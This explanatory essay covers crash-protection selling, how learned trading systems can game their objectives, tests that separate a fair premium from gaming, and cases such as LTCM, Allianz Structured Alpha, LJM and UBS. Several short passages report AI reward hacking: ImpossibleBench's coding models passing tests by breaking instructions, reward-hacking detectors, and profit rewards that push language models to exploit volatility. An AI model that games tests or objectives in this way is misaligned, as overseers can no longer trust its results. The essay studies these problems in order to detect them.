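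Most deep-hedging research uses simulated prices and compares the network with a classical hedge that mostly or entirely ignores trading costs. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) argues that both choices tend to favour the network. The main Montreal experiment has the same limits, and it covers only one call option.

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) used real S&P 500 option prices but still left out trading costs. The hedger owned a call and bet against the index to offset it, so it was not selling tail risk. The score penalised daily losses and gave no credit for daily gains. For each year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a network on earlier data and compared it with a delta hedge.

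In every year, the network's average bet against the index was smaller than delta hedging required. This was reasonable because a full delta hedge is often too large. When the index falls, implied volatility usually rises, which supports the call's price. But the smaller hedge also left the portfolio exposed to the market, and this exposure was usually profitable. The network's average profit was higher than the delta hedge's in eight of the nine years.

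The exception was 2022, the only year in which the network did significantly worse than the delta hedge on the score it had trained on. The index fell by 19.9% that year, and rising volatility did little to support call prices. On days when the index and the call both fell, the network's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, while the delta hedge recovered 101%.

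## How to tell a premium from a gamed objective

A gamed objective is harder to spot for a fund that trains a system to make money than for a bank that asked for a hedge. Four tests help distinguish it from a fair premium, and each misses some cases that another catches.

### The fair-price test

The tester adjusts prices in a simulated market so that selling crash protection earns nothing on average, then retrains the system. The premium can no longer explain any selling, so if the system still sells protection, its score must reward something else about the position.

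The seller who gains 1 unit in 99% of months and loses 60 units in the rest would earn no premium if the monthly gain were cut to about 0.61. Drift removal has the same effect, but it reweights the simulated paths instead of changing the gain. Buehler and colleagues show that a market with no profitable strategy at one level of trading costs has none at any higher level, so a tester can safely assume costs slightly below the real ones. CVaR is unsuitable for calculating the weights because it can give some paths zero weight, which deletes them from the test.

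The earlier trading book with a VaR limit fails this test. Selling options at a price equal to their expected payout lowered its reported VaR, so a system with that limit would have a reason to sell even at that price.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies similar logic to AI models that write code. It changes the automated tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set. Zhong and colleagues discarded some altered tasks from that set because the original solution, or no solution at all, still passed. A tester who reprices a market needs a similar check, such as a new search for any remaining profit.

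When testing the Sharpe ratio, the tester should remove only the extra premium on options. Selling options then still raises the ratio, as it did in the earlier market with Black-Scholes prices, so the ratio fails the test. If the tester instead removes every premium, including the ordinary reward for holding shares, real and risk-neutral probabilities are equal. The formula of Goetzmann and colleagues then gives a maximum Sharpe ratio of zero, so the system gains nothing from any position and the ratio passes.

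A system can also pass while taking far too much risk. If the system is scored on average profit, the repriced trade scores zero at every size, so it has no reason to sell any. At real prices, the same scoring would lead it to take the largest position its designers allow.

A strategy can also fail the test without gaming its objective. A principal who already owns too many puts has a good reason to sell some at a fair price, so the test must include everything else the principal holds. Poor training may also explain the failure. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained a simulated broker in a market whose best strategy was already known, and verified that the reward was correct. When clients' orders varied at random, the broker's trades were still inaccurate after four million training steps, although networks of the same design could learn the right trades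 when shown them. The tester should therefore check whether the position raises the score in the repriced market, because if it does not, the problem is poor training.

### The informed-principal test

The direct way to find out what the principal wants is to show them the whole payoff, including the crash, and ask whether they would accept it.

With L = 60 and capital of 1,000, the description might read: "You will earn 0.1% in most months. You will lose 6% in about one month out of 100, and the chance of at least one such loss in ten years is about 70%." With capital of 100, the monthly gain becomes 1% and the loss becomes 60%. Many people who would accept the first description would refuse the second.

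Software cannot replace this conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents automatic detectors for several kinds of gaming. About 78% of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases, and they found about 82% of the cases that experts had identified. But the detector for specification gaming compares the training score with a separate measure of the true objective. Five experts first had to agree on what the true objectives were, over three rounds of discussion.

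A client needs to be told more than the name of the score a trading system is trained to maximise. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) describes systems rewarded with a version of the Sharpe ratio. This reward improved their performance, but generally did not make them more risk-averse than a method that ignored volatility in training. The paper suggests that the ratio helped mainly by putting rewards on a common scale. A client told that such a system "maximises risk-adjusted return" might wrongly expect it to be cautious.

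A list of positions may not be enough either, since a system can imitate a written put by trading only shares. The tester should run the strategy through simulated crashes, including sudden ones, and show the principal the results.

The principal's answer is only as reliable as the crash odds in the description, and nobody knows the true odds. The answer also depends on how the description is worded. A projected loss in dollars might have worried the Art Institute of Chicago's officials more than a 30% threshold did.

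### The replication test

The replication test checks whether a cheap, mechanical rule for writing options would have produced the same returns as the strategy. Jurek and Stafford found that such a rule did so for hedge funds. The tester chooses the rule's strike and leverage using the first part of the strategy's record, then compares the rule's returns with the strategy's over the rest, especially in the worst months. Goetzmann and colleagues cite research that found that returns from merger arbitrage, a strategy that bets on announced takeovers going through, resembled those of written options, because the strategy gains a little on most deals and loses a lot when one collapses.

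If the system's returns closely match those of a put-selling rule, the system is selling crash protection, and the principal can use the rule as a cheaper alternative. The tester can also use the rule's losses in past crashes to estimate the system's. A system trained from 2013 to 2019 has no record of October 1987 or 2008, but Cboe's put-selling index covers both.

This works poorly on a calm record because many different put-writing rules would match it equally well. A poor match doesn't rule out crash risk, which may come from currencies or credit. A match with written puts doesn't show whether they were a good bargain or whether the principal wanted them.

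### The utility test

A better score could make some of this detective work unnecessary. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, Goetzmann and colleagues derived a measure that resembles the average of an investor's utility over the return history. For monthly returns it is

Θ = 12/(1 − ρ) × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ)),

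where r is the strategy's return in a month, f is the risk-free return and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk. A result of 2% means that the strategy is worth as much to this investor as a riskless asset paying 2% a year above the risk-free rate.

Suppose the seller with L = 60 has capital of 100, the interest rate is zero and ρ is 3. The measure then uses the average of one divided by the square of each month's growth factor. A gain of 1% counts as 1/1.01², or 0.980, and a loss of 60% counts as 1/0.4², or 6.25. The average is 0.99 × 0.980 + 0.01 × 6.25 = 1.033. Multiplying its logarithm, 0.0325, by 12/(−2) gives a measure of about −19.5% a year. With capital of 1,000, the two returns are +0.1% and −6%, the average is 0.99934, and the measure is +0.4% a year.

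The next table adds other sizes. The seller rescales the position each month, so that the percentages stay the same.

| Capital per unit of monthly gain | Share lost in a crash | Average return a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | +7.8% | minus infinity |
| 100 | 60% | +4.7% | −19.5% |
| 219 | 27% | +2.1% | 0% |
| 396 | 15% | +1.2% | +0.65% |
| 1,000 | 6% | +0.5% | +0.4% |

Every row has the same premium and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.22, and only the position size differs. A score based on average return would favour the top row, in which the seller eventually loses everything. The measure is highest when a crash takes about 15% of capital, close to the 14% limit implied by Jurek and Stafford's investor. When L = 150, the measure is negative at every position size because there is no premium to collect.

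*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) lists four properties that make the measure hard to game. It rises with returns. It is concave, so each further gain adds less, and borrowing more or adding unrewarded risk does not raise the score. It treats each period separately, which removes the incentive to borrow more after a bad start or retreat to cash after a good one. It uses a power function, which keeps it consistent with standard theories of market prices.

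But the tester has to choose ρ. Goetzmann and colleagues used values from 2 to 4, which according to Rácz suit portfolios with leverage between 1.75 and 0.75, a range that covers most funds. The choice can change the ranking. In the earlier market with a boom, an ordinary year and a slump, the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio scores 5.2% and the index 5.1% when ρ is 3. When ρ is 4, the payoff scores 3.9% and the index 4.0%. These differences are small, but an optimiser will exploit them. Rácz therefore gives a formula for choosing ρ so that the benchmark is the best holding for someone with no special information. The formula divides the benchmark's expected return above the risk-free rate by its variance, both in logarithms.

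A popular shortcut replaces the formula with the average return minus a multiple of the variance. On 32 Hungarian funds, Rácz found that the two versions gave almost identical rankings, although the shortcut penalised risk less. The gap is much larger for a crash seller. With capital of 100, the shortcut gives about −9%, while the formula gives −19.5%.

The measure also depends on honest reporting. Managers can smooth returns by spreading a loss on hard-to-price assets over several months. This can raise the measure, although Rácz claims it cannot. Under the formula with ρ set to 3, reporting months of −9% and +11% as two months of +1% raises the measure from −5.7% to +11.9%.

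The measure's most serious weakness is that it cannot detect a crash missing from the data. With capital of 100, a three-year record without a loss gives 11.9% whether L is 60 or 150. The *doubt ratio*, which other researchers derived from the measure, can give a warning. It estimates how risk-averse a manager would have to be to choose such smooth returns, and is roughly one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance. A crash-free record that averages 1% a month with a standard deviation of 1% has a ratio of about 200. Rácz reports that 34 of 1,710 hedge funds had ratios above 150, and that other statistical checks flagged 80% of those 34 as suspicious. A skilled manager who takes very little risk could also have a high ratio, so a high ratio is only a reason to investigate.

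The measure is also safer for ranking strategies than for setting managers' pay, given the result in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*.

### How long a calm record must be

Foster, Stine and Young (2011) worked out in *A Markov Test for Alpha* how much a fund must earn for its record to be convincing even if the fund might be hiding crash risk. If a fund starts with $1 and takes only fair bets, its average value stays at $1. Its chance of reaching $20 by a fixed date is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed $1. So a fund must grow twentyfold, after subtracting the risk-free rate and adjusting for market moves, for its record to be significant at the usual 5% level.

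An invented fund called Piggyback holds the S&P 500 and tries to add 2% every six months through an options position that has about a 2% chance of bankrupting it each time. The position adds nothing on average, and the fund has about a 37% chance of lasting 25 years. The standard test for alpha gave Piggyback a t-statistic of 17, when about 2 is usually enough to count as significant. The new test gave a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant.

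A seller who starts with capital of 100 and gains 1% a month needs 301 months, or about 25 years, without a loss to grow it twentyfold. If L is 99, the seller earns no premium and has a 4.9% chance of going that long without a loss, which is close to the test's 5% limit.

The more strategies someone searches through, the stronger the evidence for the best one must be. Foster and colleagues found a p-value of 0.00095 for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, but note that if it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected figure would be an unimpressive 0.475. By the same correction, the best of 1,000 trading rules would have to grow 20,000-fold to be convincing, which takes about 83 years at 1% a month.

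*A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Young and Foster, 2011) reports that a closely related version of this test loses little statistical power when the required significance is high. Even so, few learned strategies will have a record long enough to pass, so most of the evidence for a premium has to come from longer histories of the same kind of trade.

### Two questions and a third diagnosis

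The verdict on a strategy depends on whether its trades earn a premium and whether the principal, knowing the full payoff, wants the exposure.

| | Informed principal wants it | Informed principal does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **A premium exists** | Fair premium | Gamed objective that earns real income |
| **No premium exists** | A preference the principal pays for | Gamed objective that earns nothing for the risk |

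A reinsurer with ample reserves that sells protection with L = 60 belongs in the top left. The bank whose hedging network speculated on the index belongs in the top right. The VaR-limited trader who sells options at their expected payout belongs in the bottom right.

The table leaves out cases in which the objective is right but the estimated probability of a crash is wrong. Suppose a designer scores a system with the manipulation-proof measure, has capital of 1,000 and believes that crashes come in 1% of months. The measure is +0.4%, so the system sells. If crashes actually come in 2% of months, the measure is −0.4% and the trade is a bad one. Buehler and colleagues warn that training on a rising market can cause the same error.

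To tell an estimation error from gaming, the designer can correct the crash probability and train the system again. In this example the system then stops selling, so the estimate was at fault. If the probability was already right and the score is average profit, the system keeps selling up to its limit, and the score is at fault. Since nobody knows the true probability, the designer should try a range of plausible values. If the system sells when the probability is set to 1% but stops at 2%, its strategy depends on a probability that could take decades to estimate.

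### Hard cases

A strategy can earn a real premium but take it at a ruinous size, such as L = 60 with capital of 100. The fair-price test doesn't detect this if the score is average profit, and the replication test may match the strategy to a sensible put-writing rule with more leverage. The informed-principal and utility tests do detect it. The objective has been gamed, but the principal may still want some of the premium, so the remedy is to shrink the position rather than ban the trade. Cutting it to about a quarter of its size changes the result from −19.5% to +0.65%.

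Some clients want smooth reported returns and know why the returns are smooth. For such a client, the system may keep selling protection at fair prices, and its doubt ratio may be very high. If the client has seen the full payoff and still wants it, the system is serving its purpose, so it is not gaming the objective. But the client may want smooth reports to reassure someone else. For example, trustees might approve the strategy to avoid awkward questions from donors. The trustees are managing other people's money, and the donors have not seen the payoff.

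A system may sell crash protection only because its data held no crash, and its own record can't show whether this is so. The utility test gives such a system a high score, and reweighting cannot add paths that the simulator never produces. The best approach is to find a mechanical rule that the strategy resembles, add that rule's losses from earlier crashes to the training data, and retrain the system. If it stops selling, the diagnosis is honest error. That diagnosis is harder to defend if the designers could easily have found a longer history, or chose the calm period because it gave better results.

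Critics could object that a score based on realised profit ignores events that did not happen. *Trade-R1* (2026), a paper on training language models to make financial decisions, warns that rewarding realised profit alone can encourage policies that exploit volatility. The criticism is fair, but adding the missing crash still shows which repair is needed.

The hardest case is a principal who gains because others bear the loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, note that a trader may rationally risk enormous losses because even a trader who brings down a bank loses only a job and perhaps a reputation. They prove that in many standard markets, a limit on CVaR does not reduce the expected utility such a trader can achieve.

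A loss of 1,000 that comes once in 1,000 months and a loss of 10,000 that comes once in 10,000 months both have an expected cost of 1 a month. Each also adds about 100 to the 99% CVaR if it falls within the worst 1% of cases. If buyers pay more per unit of expected loss for protection against the rarer event, the trader can collect more income for the same CVaR by selling that protection instead. The trader's expected loss stays about the same, so the trader can gain again by selling protection against a still rarer event. The proof requires the price of protection, relative to the chance of needing it, to rise without limit as the event becomes more extreme. This is true in the Black-Scholes market but not in every market.

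If the trader is the principal, the answer to the informed-principal test is clearly yes, and the strategy would not count as gamed under the table. To get a useful answer, the tester must ask whoever would bear the loss. Armstrong and Brigo also found that a limit based on an ordinary risk-averse utility function can restrain such a trader in reasonable markets, even if the function is only modestly risk-averse. A firm could therefore use a score like the manipulation-proof measure to limit traders as well as rank them. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) makes a similar suggestion. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) adds that the negative result for CVaR applies to a fixed limit, and that the situation is very different when the firm applies its limits dynamically as trading proceeds.

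## When the loss falls on the firm or its clients

A firm that trades with its own money bears its own losses, so it has good reason to be careful. It can still ruin itself by making a trade too large, even if the trade is profitable on average. Clients have a further problem because the person who decides how much to trade often earns fees while the trade does well but doesn't share the losses when it fails.

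### How size turns a good bet into ruin

Take again the seller who gains 1 unit in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60 in the other, for an average of 0.39 a month. Suppose this seller reinvests every gain and keeps the position at a constant share of capital. If the monthly gain is a share x of capital, a calm month multiplies capital by 1 + x and a crash multiplies it by 1 − 60x. Over many months these factors multiply together, so the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

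growth per month = 0.99 × ln(1 + x) + 0.01 × ln(1 − 60x).

Growth is highest where the slope of this formula is zero, which is at x = 0.65%. A crash then costs 39% of capital.

| Monthly gain, % of capital | Share lost in a crash | Average return a year | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 19.5% | +1.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.65 | 39% | +3.0% | +1.8% |
| 1.0 | 60% | +4.7% | +0.8% |
| 1.1 | 66% | +5.1% | about 0% |
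| 1.5 | 90% | +7.0% | −9.5% |

The average return keeps rising with size, but growth turns negative once a crash costs more than about two-thirds of capital. The two columns differ because a few lucky sellers pull the average up. If a large number of sellers start with $100 each and lose 90% in each crash, their average wealth after 100 months is $179. The 37% who have had no crash hold $443 each and together own about nine-tenths of the money. Another 37% have had one crash and hold $44 each, and the rest hold less than $5 each.

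An optimiser that maximises the average logarithm of wealth, instead of average wealth, would stop at 0.65%. This score is equivalent to the manipulation-proof measure of Goetzmann and colleagues with ρ close to 1. It still allows a crash loss of 39%, more than twice the 15% that suited an investor with ρ of 3. A larger position would add risk and reduce growth, so nobody has a good reason to take one.

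The best position size also depends heavily on the chance of a crash. If crashes come in 1.3% of months instead of 1%, the best size falls from one that gains 0.65% of capital in a month without a crash to one that gains about 0.35%. A seller who stays at the larger size has no long-run growth. That error of 0.3 percentage points is less than half the gap that would take 81 years of data to detect. A seller who trades at half the size that is best for a 1% crash rate gives up about 30% of the growth if that rate is right, but still grows by about 0.5% a year if the rate is 1.3%.

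Lleo and Ziemba, who studied trading disasters at hedge funds and banks, treat this kind of over-betting as one of their main themes.

### Margin calls and forced closing

In the growth formula, the seller loses money only when an option pays out. In practice, sellers have to post collateral, and the amount depends on what the option would cost to buy back today.

Suppose a fund with capital of 10 sells a five-year option on an index that stands at 100, with a strike of 100. Ignoring interest and dividends, the Black-Scholes price is 17.7 if implied volatility is 20%. If implied volatility then rises to 40%, the same option costs 34.5, even though the index has not moved. The buyer asks for another 16.8 of collateral. The fund does not have it, so it must buy the option back at the higher price, which bankrupts it. If it had been able to wait until the option expired, it might have owed nothing.

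The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of senior American regulators, warned in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that collateral calls can leave a heavily indebted fund very little time to find cash, especially when prices are moving violently. *Leverage Aversion and Portfolio Optimality* points out that standard portfolio optimisation, which measures risk only by volatility, leaves out margin calls, forced sales at bad prices and losses larger than the investor's capital. A learned strategy would also miss these risks if its simulator recorded only what each option paid at expiry.

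### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund led by the celebrated bond trader John Meriwether, began trading in 1994. Its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. Most of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together, but in 1997 it also began selling volatility on a large scale.

The sociologist MacKenzie writes in *Arbitrage* that banks were then selling savings products that offered the gains on a share index with a guaranteed limit on losses. The banks wanted long-dated options to cover themselves, but few firms would sell any. Five-year options on the S&P 500 came to imply volatility of 20% a year or more, although the index's actual volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years. LTCM sold large quantities of these options and hedged them with index futures. It stood to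 profit if the index was less volatile than the options implied.

The fund had also increased its leverage. At the end of 1997 it returned about $2.7 billion to investors, cutting its capital to $4.8 billion, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By August 1998 it held assets of more than $125 billion, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

In August, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets. LTCM lost $1.8 billion of its remaining $4.1 billion that month. In early September, Meriwether wrote to investors about the loss, and the letter was on the internet within minutes.

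LTCM's trading partners now expected it to fail, which gave them a reason to value its options as unfavourably to the fund as they plausibly could. If LTCM collapsed, a bank that had bought options from it would lose that protection but keep the collateral. One banker later explained that his bank therefore preferred to assume volatility of 40% rather than 30%. For the five-year option in the earlier example, the higher figure alone would add about 8 to the collateral for each 100 of the index. LTCM could dispute a valuation by asking three outside dealers for prices, but those dealers also expected it to fail. MacKenzie reports that the index options cost the fund about $1 billion in September, nearly half of that month's losses.

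On 23 September, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The original owners kept $400 million, about a tenth of what they had recently held.

Another of LTCM's trades shows how being forced to close a position makes a temporary loss permanent. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on the same company's income, but Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than they should have in 1997, and LTCM bet that the gap would close. During the crisis it widened to more than 17%. The gap closed in 2001, but LTCM no longer existed by then. The options were less certain to pay off, because a seller who waited could still have lost money if shares had stayed volatile for five years.

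Writers on the crisis disagree about how reckless LTCM had been. MacKenzie notes that its leverage was about the same as the average for the five largest investment banks, and that its actual volatility before 1998, at 11% a year, was below the 14.5% its own model predicted. He gives more weight to the fact that other firms had copied its trades and then sold at the same time. But the President's Working Group on Financial Markets makes a good case against the comparison with banks, which often have other income and sources of cash to draw on when a trade goes wrong. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk by relying on a short history. The correlations between its trades had been 0.1 or less over five years. To be cautious, LTCM tested its portfolio with correlations of about 0.3, but in the crisis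 they reached about 0.7.

LTCM had also taken the sensible precaution of making investors leave their money in the fund for at least three years. This protected it from withdrawals but not from demands for collateral.

### How a manager with no skill can look skilled

LTCM's partners lost heavily alongside their investors, but other managers have much less to lose. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) showed that a manager with no ability can produce an excellent record and earn large fees from it.

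Suppose the interest rate is zero and such a manager starts a fund with $100 million, aiming to show a return of 10% a year. The manager sells options that together pay the buyers $110 million if some event with a 1-in-11 chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. At a fair price, the options bring in $10 million, which gives the fund exactly the $110 million it might have to pay. With probability 10/11, the event doesn't happen and the fund keeps the $110 million. Otherwise it loses everything. The average outcome is $100 million, so the trade doesn't raise the fund's expected value.

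The chance of five good years in a row is (1/1.1)^5, or 0.62. If the manager takes a fifth of each year's gain, the expected fees over five years are $8.8 million. The clients' expected wealth falls by the same amount, to $91.2 million. In a version with 4% interest, a slightly riskier bet and the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of assets and 20% of gains, Foster and Young calculate that the manager can expect more than $19 million.

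They also prove that an unskilled manager can reproduce any series of returns that never falls below a benchmark, without knowing how a skilled investor would have earned them. The manager's chance of success is one divided by the fund's total growth relative to the benchmark, which is the highest chance that fair bets allow.

In *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps*, Chondrogiannis (2022) finds a related conflict when prices and volatility can jump and managers receive bonuses for gains but don't share in losses.

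### Why changing the pay does not solve it

Delaying the manager's pay is only a partial remedy. Suppose the manager receives nothing until the end of the fifth year and then takes a fifth of the total gain of $61 million, or $12.2 million. The unskilled manager still has a 62% chance of getting it, so expected pay falls only from $8.8 million to $7.6 million.

A clawback, which makes the manager repay earlier bonuses after a crash, does about as well. It reduces expected pay to $7.3 million. Under either scheme, the manager's worst outcome is to earn nothing.

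Making managers forfeit a deposit if the fund crashes can drive away unskilled managers, but a deposit large enough to do so drives away skilled ones too. Suppose the manager has to deposit $20 million at the start. The unskilled manager then has a 62% chance of gaining $12.2 million and a 38% chance of losing $20 million, which averages out to zero, so there is no longer any point in running the fund. A skilled manager who can really earn 10% a year could have invested that $20 million privately and made $12.2 million in five years, the same as the fee for running the fund. The two amounts are equal whatever return the manager aims for, provided the deposit earns only the risk-free rate.

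In a 2008 update of the paper, Foster and Young found that two other common remedies also fail. Many funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns no performance fee until the fund has recovered earlier losses. A high-water mark does not affect the unskilled manager, whose fund has no losses until the one that destroys it. Some funds also require managers to invest their own money. But the options are fairly priced, so that money does no worse on average than it would in a safe asset. The requirement would deter only a manager who disliked the risk.

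None of these remedies can reliably separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Foster and Young's later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, shows that no scheme based only on returns can do so, because it must pay two managers with the same record the same amount.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful. In their model, managers who want to seem skilled do best by secretly selling disaster insurance, and impatient managers are the most tempted. They propose a long-term contract in which the payment date depends on the manager's cumulative performance. It works because a gamble can distort a manager's reputation only for a while, and true skill eventually shows. That could take a long time, however. In the earlier example, 39% of the unskilled managers would still have a perfect record after ten years.

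Seeing the fund's positions is much quicker. A client who looked at the unskilled manager's holdings on the first day would find an obligation to pay $110 million. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* finds that delayed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Even disclosure has limits, since Lo's hypothetical fund imitated a written put using only shares and cash. Foster and Young call it extremely challenging to design a risk measure that managers cannot get around with derivatives.

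### Software that a firm keeps because of its record

Firms don't pay trading programs bonuses, but they still choose a program for its track record and keep it running while that record is good. Foster and Young wrote about human managers, and only part of their argument applies to programs.

The argument about copying a track record applies fully here, because it does not depend on pay. Suppose a firm tries 100 trading programs and drops any that crash. Ten can earn 10% a year without risk, and the other 90 sell fairly priced options on unrelated events. After five years, the firm still has the ten good programs and about 56 of the others, all with identical records. Only 15% of the survivors have any skill, and about five of the rest will fail in the following year.

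This can happen without anyone intending it. Foster and Young observe that an unskilled manager who sincerely believes in his talent harms investors in the same way as a con artist. Jorion notes that LTCM used the same statistics on past prices both to choose its positions and to measure their risk, a practice that by itself pushes a strategy towards bets on extreme events, such as selling options.

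A team that earns a bonus on the program's profits has the same reason as a fund manager who earns fees to avoid looking closely at the risk of rare, large losses. Delaying the bonus might make an honest team more careful, but it would not deter one that expected to be lucky.

A firm can examine its own program far more thoroughly than a client can examine a hedge fund. It can see every position, rerun the program through hypothetical crashes and retrain it at different option prices. This gives the firm information that returns alone cannot provide. Its clients usually lack that information and depend on what the firm tells them.

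### Three strategies and what clients heard about them

Between 2018 and 2020, three American option-selling strategies lost large sums for their clients. The central issue in all three regulatory cases was how firms had described the risk of a large loss, and none of the cases involved a learned strategy.

Allianz Global Investors U.S., part of the German insurer Allianz, ran a group of funds called Structured Alpha. Each fund aimed to match the return of an index such as the S&P 500 and add to it by trading options. According to the SEC (2022), the American markets regulator, about 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, invested roughly $11 billion.

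The company promised to buy puts with strikes 10% to 25% below the market to protect against a crash. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* records that the managers bought cheaper puts instead, and that from February 2018 the strikes averaged 30% to 50% below the market. If an index falls from 100 to 70, a put with a strike of 80 pays 10, while one with a strike of 55 pays nothing.

Some clients asked for evidence, and the managers falsified it. They altered more than 75 risk reports. In one, they changed a projected crash loss from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a digit. They also edited lists of positions, in one case changing a put's strike from 45% below the market to about 25% below.

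After the Covid crash of March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion in value, and investors lost over $3.2 billion of their principal. The SEC puts investors' losses at over $5 billion. The company admitted breaking securities law and agreed to plead guilty. It and its parent agreed to pay over $5 billion in restitution.

The Allianz case supports Foster and Young's doubts about high-water marks. The company charged 30% of each quarter's return above the index, subject to a high-water mark, and two of the managers received $13 million each in 2019. The case also shows how disclosing positions can fail. A separate Allianz company, whose staff's pay did not depend on the funds' results, prepared the risk reports, but some clients received them through the managers. Nobody in the firm's risk or compliance departments was responsible for checking that the funds held the promised puts.

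The LJM Preservation and Growth Fund was open to ordinary investors and held about $800 million. It sold options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts, and aimed to return 8% to 12% a year. LJM told investors and their advisers that the worst one-day loss to expect was about 20%, a figure it said it had calculated from past crises such as the failure of Lehman Brothers.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) alleges that LJM's chief risk officer doubled the fund's worst day so far, a loss of about 9%, and rounded up. LJM's daily tests based on past crises regularly showed losses well above 20%, and many times showed losses close to or above the fund's entire value. When the founder considered how to answer investors' questions about the worst case, he wrote in an email that the honest answers were ugly and that he himself would run.

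LJM also told investors that it kept its risk steady. The SEC alleged that in late 2017, when low volatility made options cheap, LJM took more risk to meet its return targets. By one internal estimate, a 5% fall in the S&P 500 and a 50% rise in implied volatility would have cost the fund 18.6% at the start of October and 61.4% at the end of January. That month, the founder rejected a plan to reduce the risk because it would have meant reporting a loss for the quarter. In the volatility spike of February 2018, LJM's broker ordered it to close all its remaining positions. Its funds lost more than $1 billion, or about 80% of their value.

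The founder denied wrongdoing and said that LJM had fully disclosed the risk of loss, according to GARP's *LJM Fund Managers Face CFTC, SEC Charges; Chief Risk Officer Settles*. The SEC (2025) reported that in June 2025 he, his co-manager and LJM's two companies accepted court judgments without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgments required them to pay about $6 million in total, far less than investors had lost.

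UBS's Yield Enhancement Strategy used clients' existing investments as collateral for trading options. It sold puts and calls on the S&P 500 and bought others further from the market price, which capped the possible loss. Between February 2016 and February 2017, UBS sold the strategy to about 600 clients, who committed about $2 billion.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), the team running the strategy generally told clients and advisers that it had gained 3% to 5% a year and lost only about 1% in its worst year. The team acknowledged losses of up to 11% in a single month but presented them as a chance to sell options at better prices. UBS estimated a potential maximum loss of 10% to 20% in internal reports that it did not share with clients or their advisers. The strategy lost 13% in December 2018 and 18% over the whole year.

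The SEC found that UBS had failed to train its advisers properly, so some of them recommended a strategy whose risks they did not understand. It did not accuse UBS of falsifying anything. UBS settled for $24.6 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### Losses that clients had agreed to risk

UBS had another group of clients in the same strategy. They had followed the team from its previous employer, Credit Suisse, and held about 300 accounts worth $1 billion. The SEC found that these clients generally understood the danger of large losses and that most, if not all, chose to continue. The settlement set up a fund to compensate the newer clients, who had not knowingly accepted the risk, and excluded those who had come from Credit Suisse.

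Consent is harder to judge at LJM, because its standard documents said that investors could lose everything, which gives some support to the founder's defence. But almost every investment carries that warning, and it doesn't indicate how likely a total loss is. An investor who asks for the worst realistic case and is told "20%" will reasonably rely on that figure rather than the warning.

How much of a loss to blame on a false description depends on what the client would otherwise have done. Suppose an LJM investor put in $100, was willing to risk losing $20 in a crash, and lost $80. If the investor would otherwise have bought a fund that really did limit losses to $20, the deception cost $60. If the investor would not have invested after learning the truth, it cost the full $80. Structured Alpha's clients might have lost money in March 2020 even with the promised puts in place, and the totals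 that regulators published do not separate out the losses those puts would have prevented.

According to the regulators, each of the three firms had internal figures that showed the risk more accurately than the information it gave clients. A firm that uses a learned strategy may have no such figures, particularly if its program trades only shares and nobody has tested it in a crash. The firm could then describe the strategy honestly and still leave clients badly misinformed. Its ignorance might not be a legal defence, because negligence is enough to break one of the rules the SEC applied to UBS.

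## When the loss spreads to the financial system

The clients of Structured Alpha and LJM had signed a contract, but a crash can also hurt people who never bought or sold protection, even when the trade was fair to both parties.

The seller in the earlier example loses 60 in one month out of 100 and still gains 0.39 a month on average. The premium compensates the seller for that loss, but not anyone the seller harms while raising the money to cover it. If each crash also costs outsiders 50, their expected cost is 0.5 a month, which is more than the seller's average gain. Economists call such a cost an externality. The seller has no financial reason to count it, and a program trained on the seller's profits won't account for it because those profits don't include it.

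A fall in prices damages the financial system when it bankrupts indebted firms or leaves banks too weak to lend. Without those effects, it only transfers wealth from forced sellers to whoever buys their shares cheaply.

### Sellers who must buy back at once

In early 2018, several exchange-traded products let ordinary investors bet against the VIX. They sold VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the index, and were designed to return the opposite of each day's change in the futures price. To do this, a product had to end every day with a short position equal to its assets.

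Suppose a product has assets of 100 and is short 100 of futures. If futures rise by 20%, it loses 20 and has 80 left, but its short position has grown to 120. It must buy back 40 before the day ends to match its assets. Products that promised twice the rise in futures also had to buy. With assets of 100 and futures worth 200, a 20% rise takes the assets to 140 and the futures to 240, so the product must buy another 40 to reach its new target of 280.

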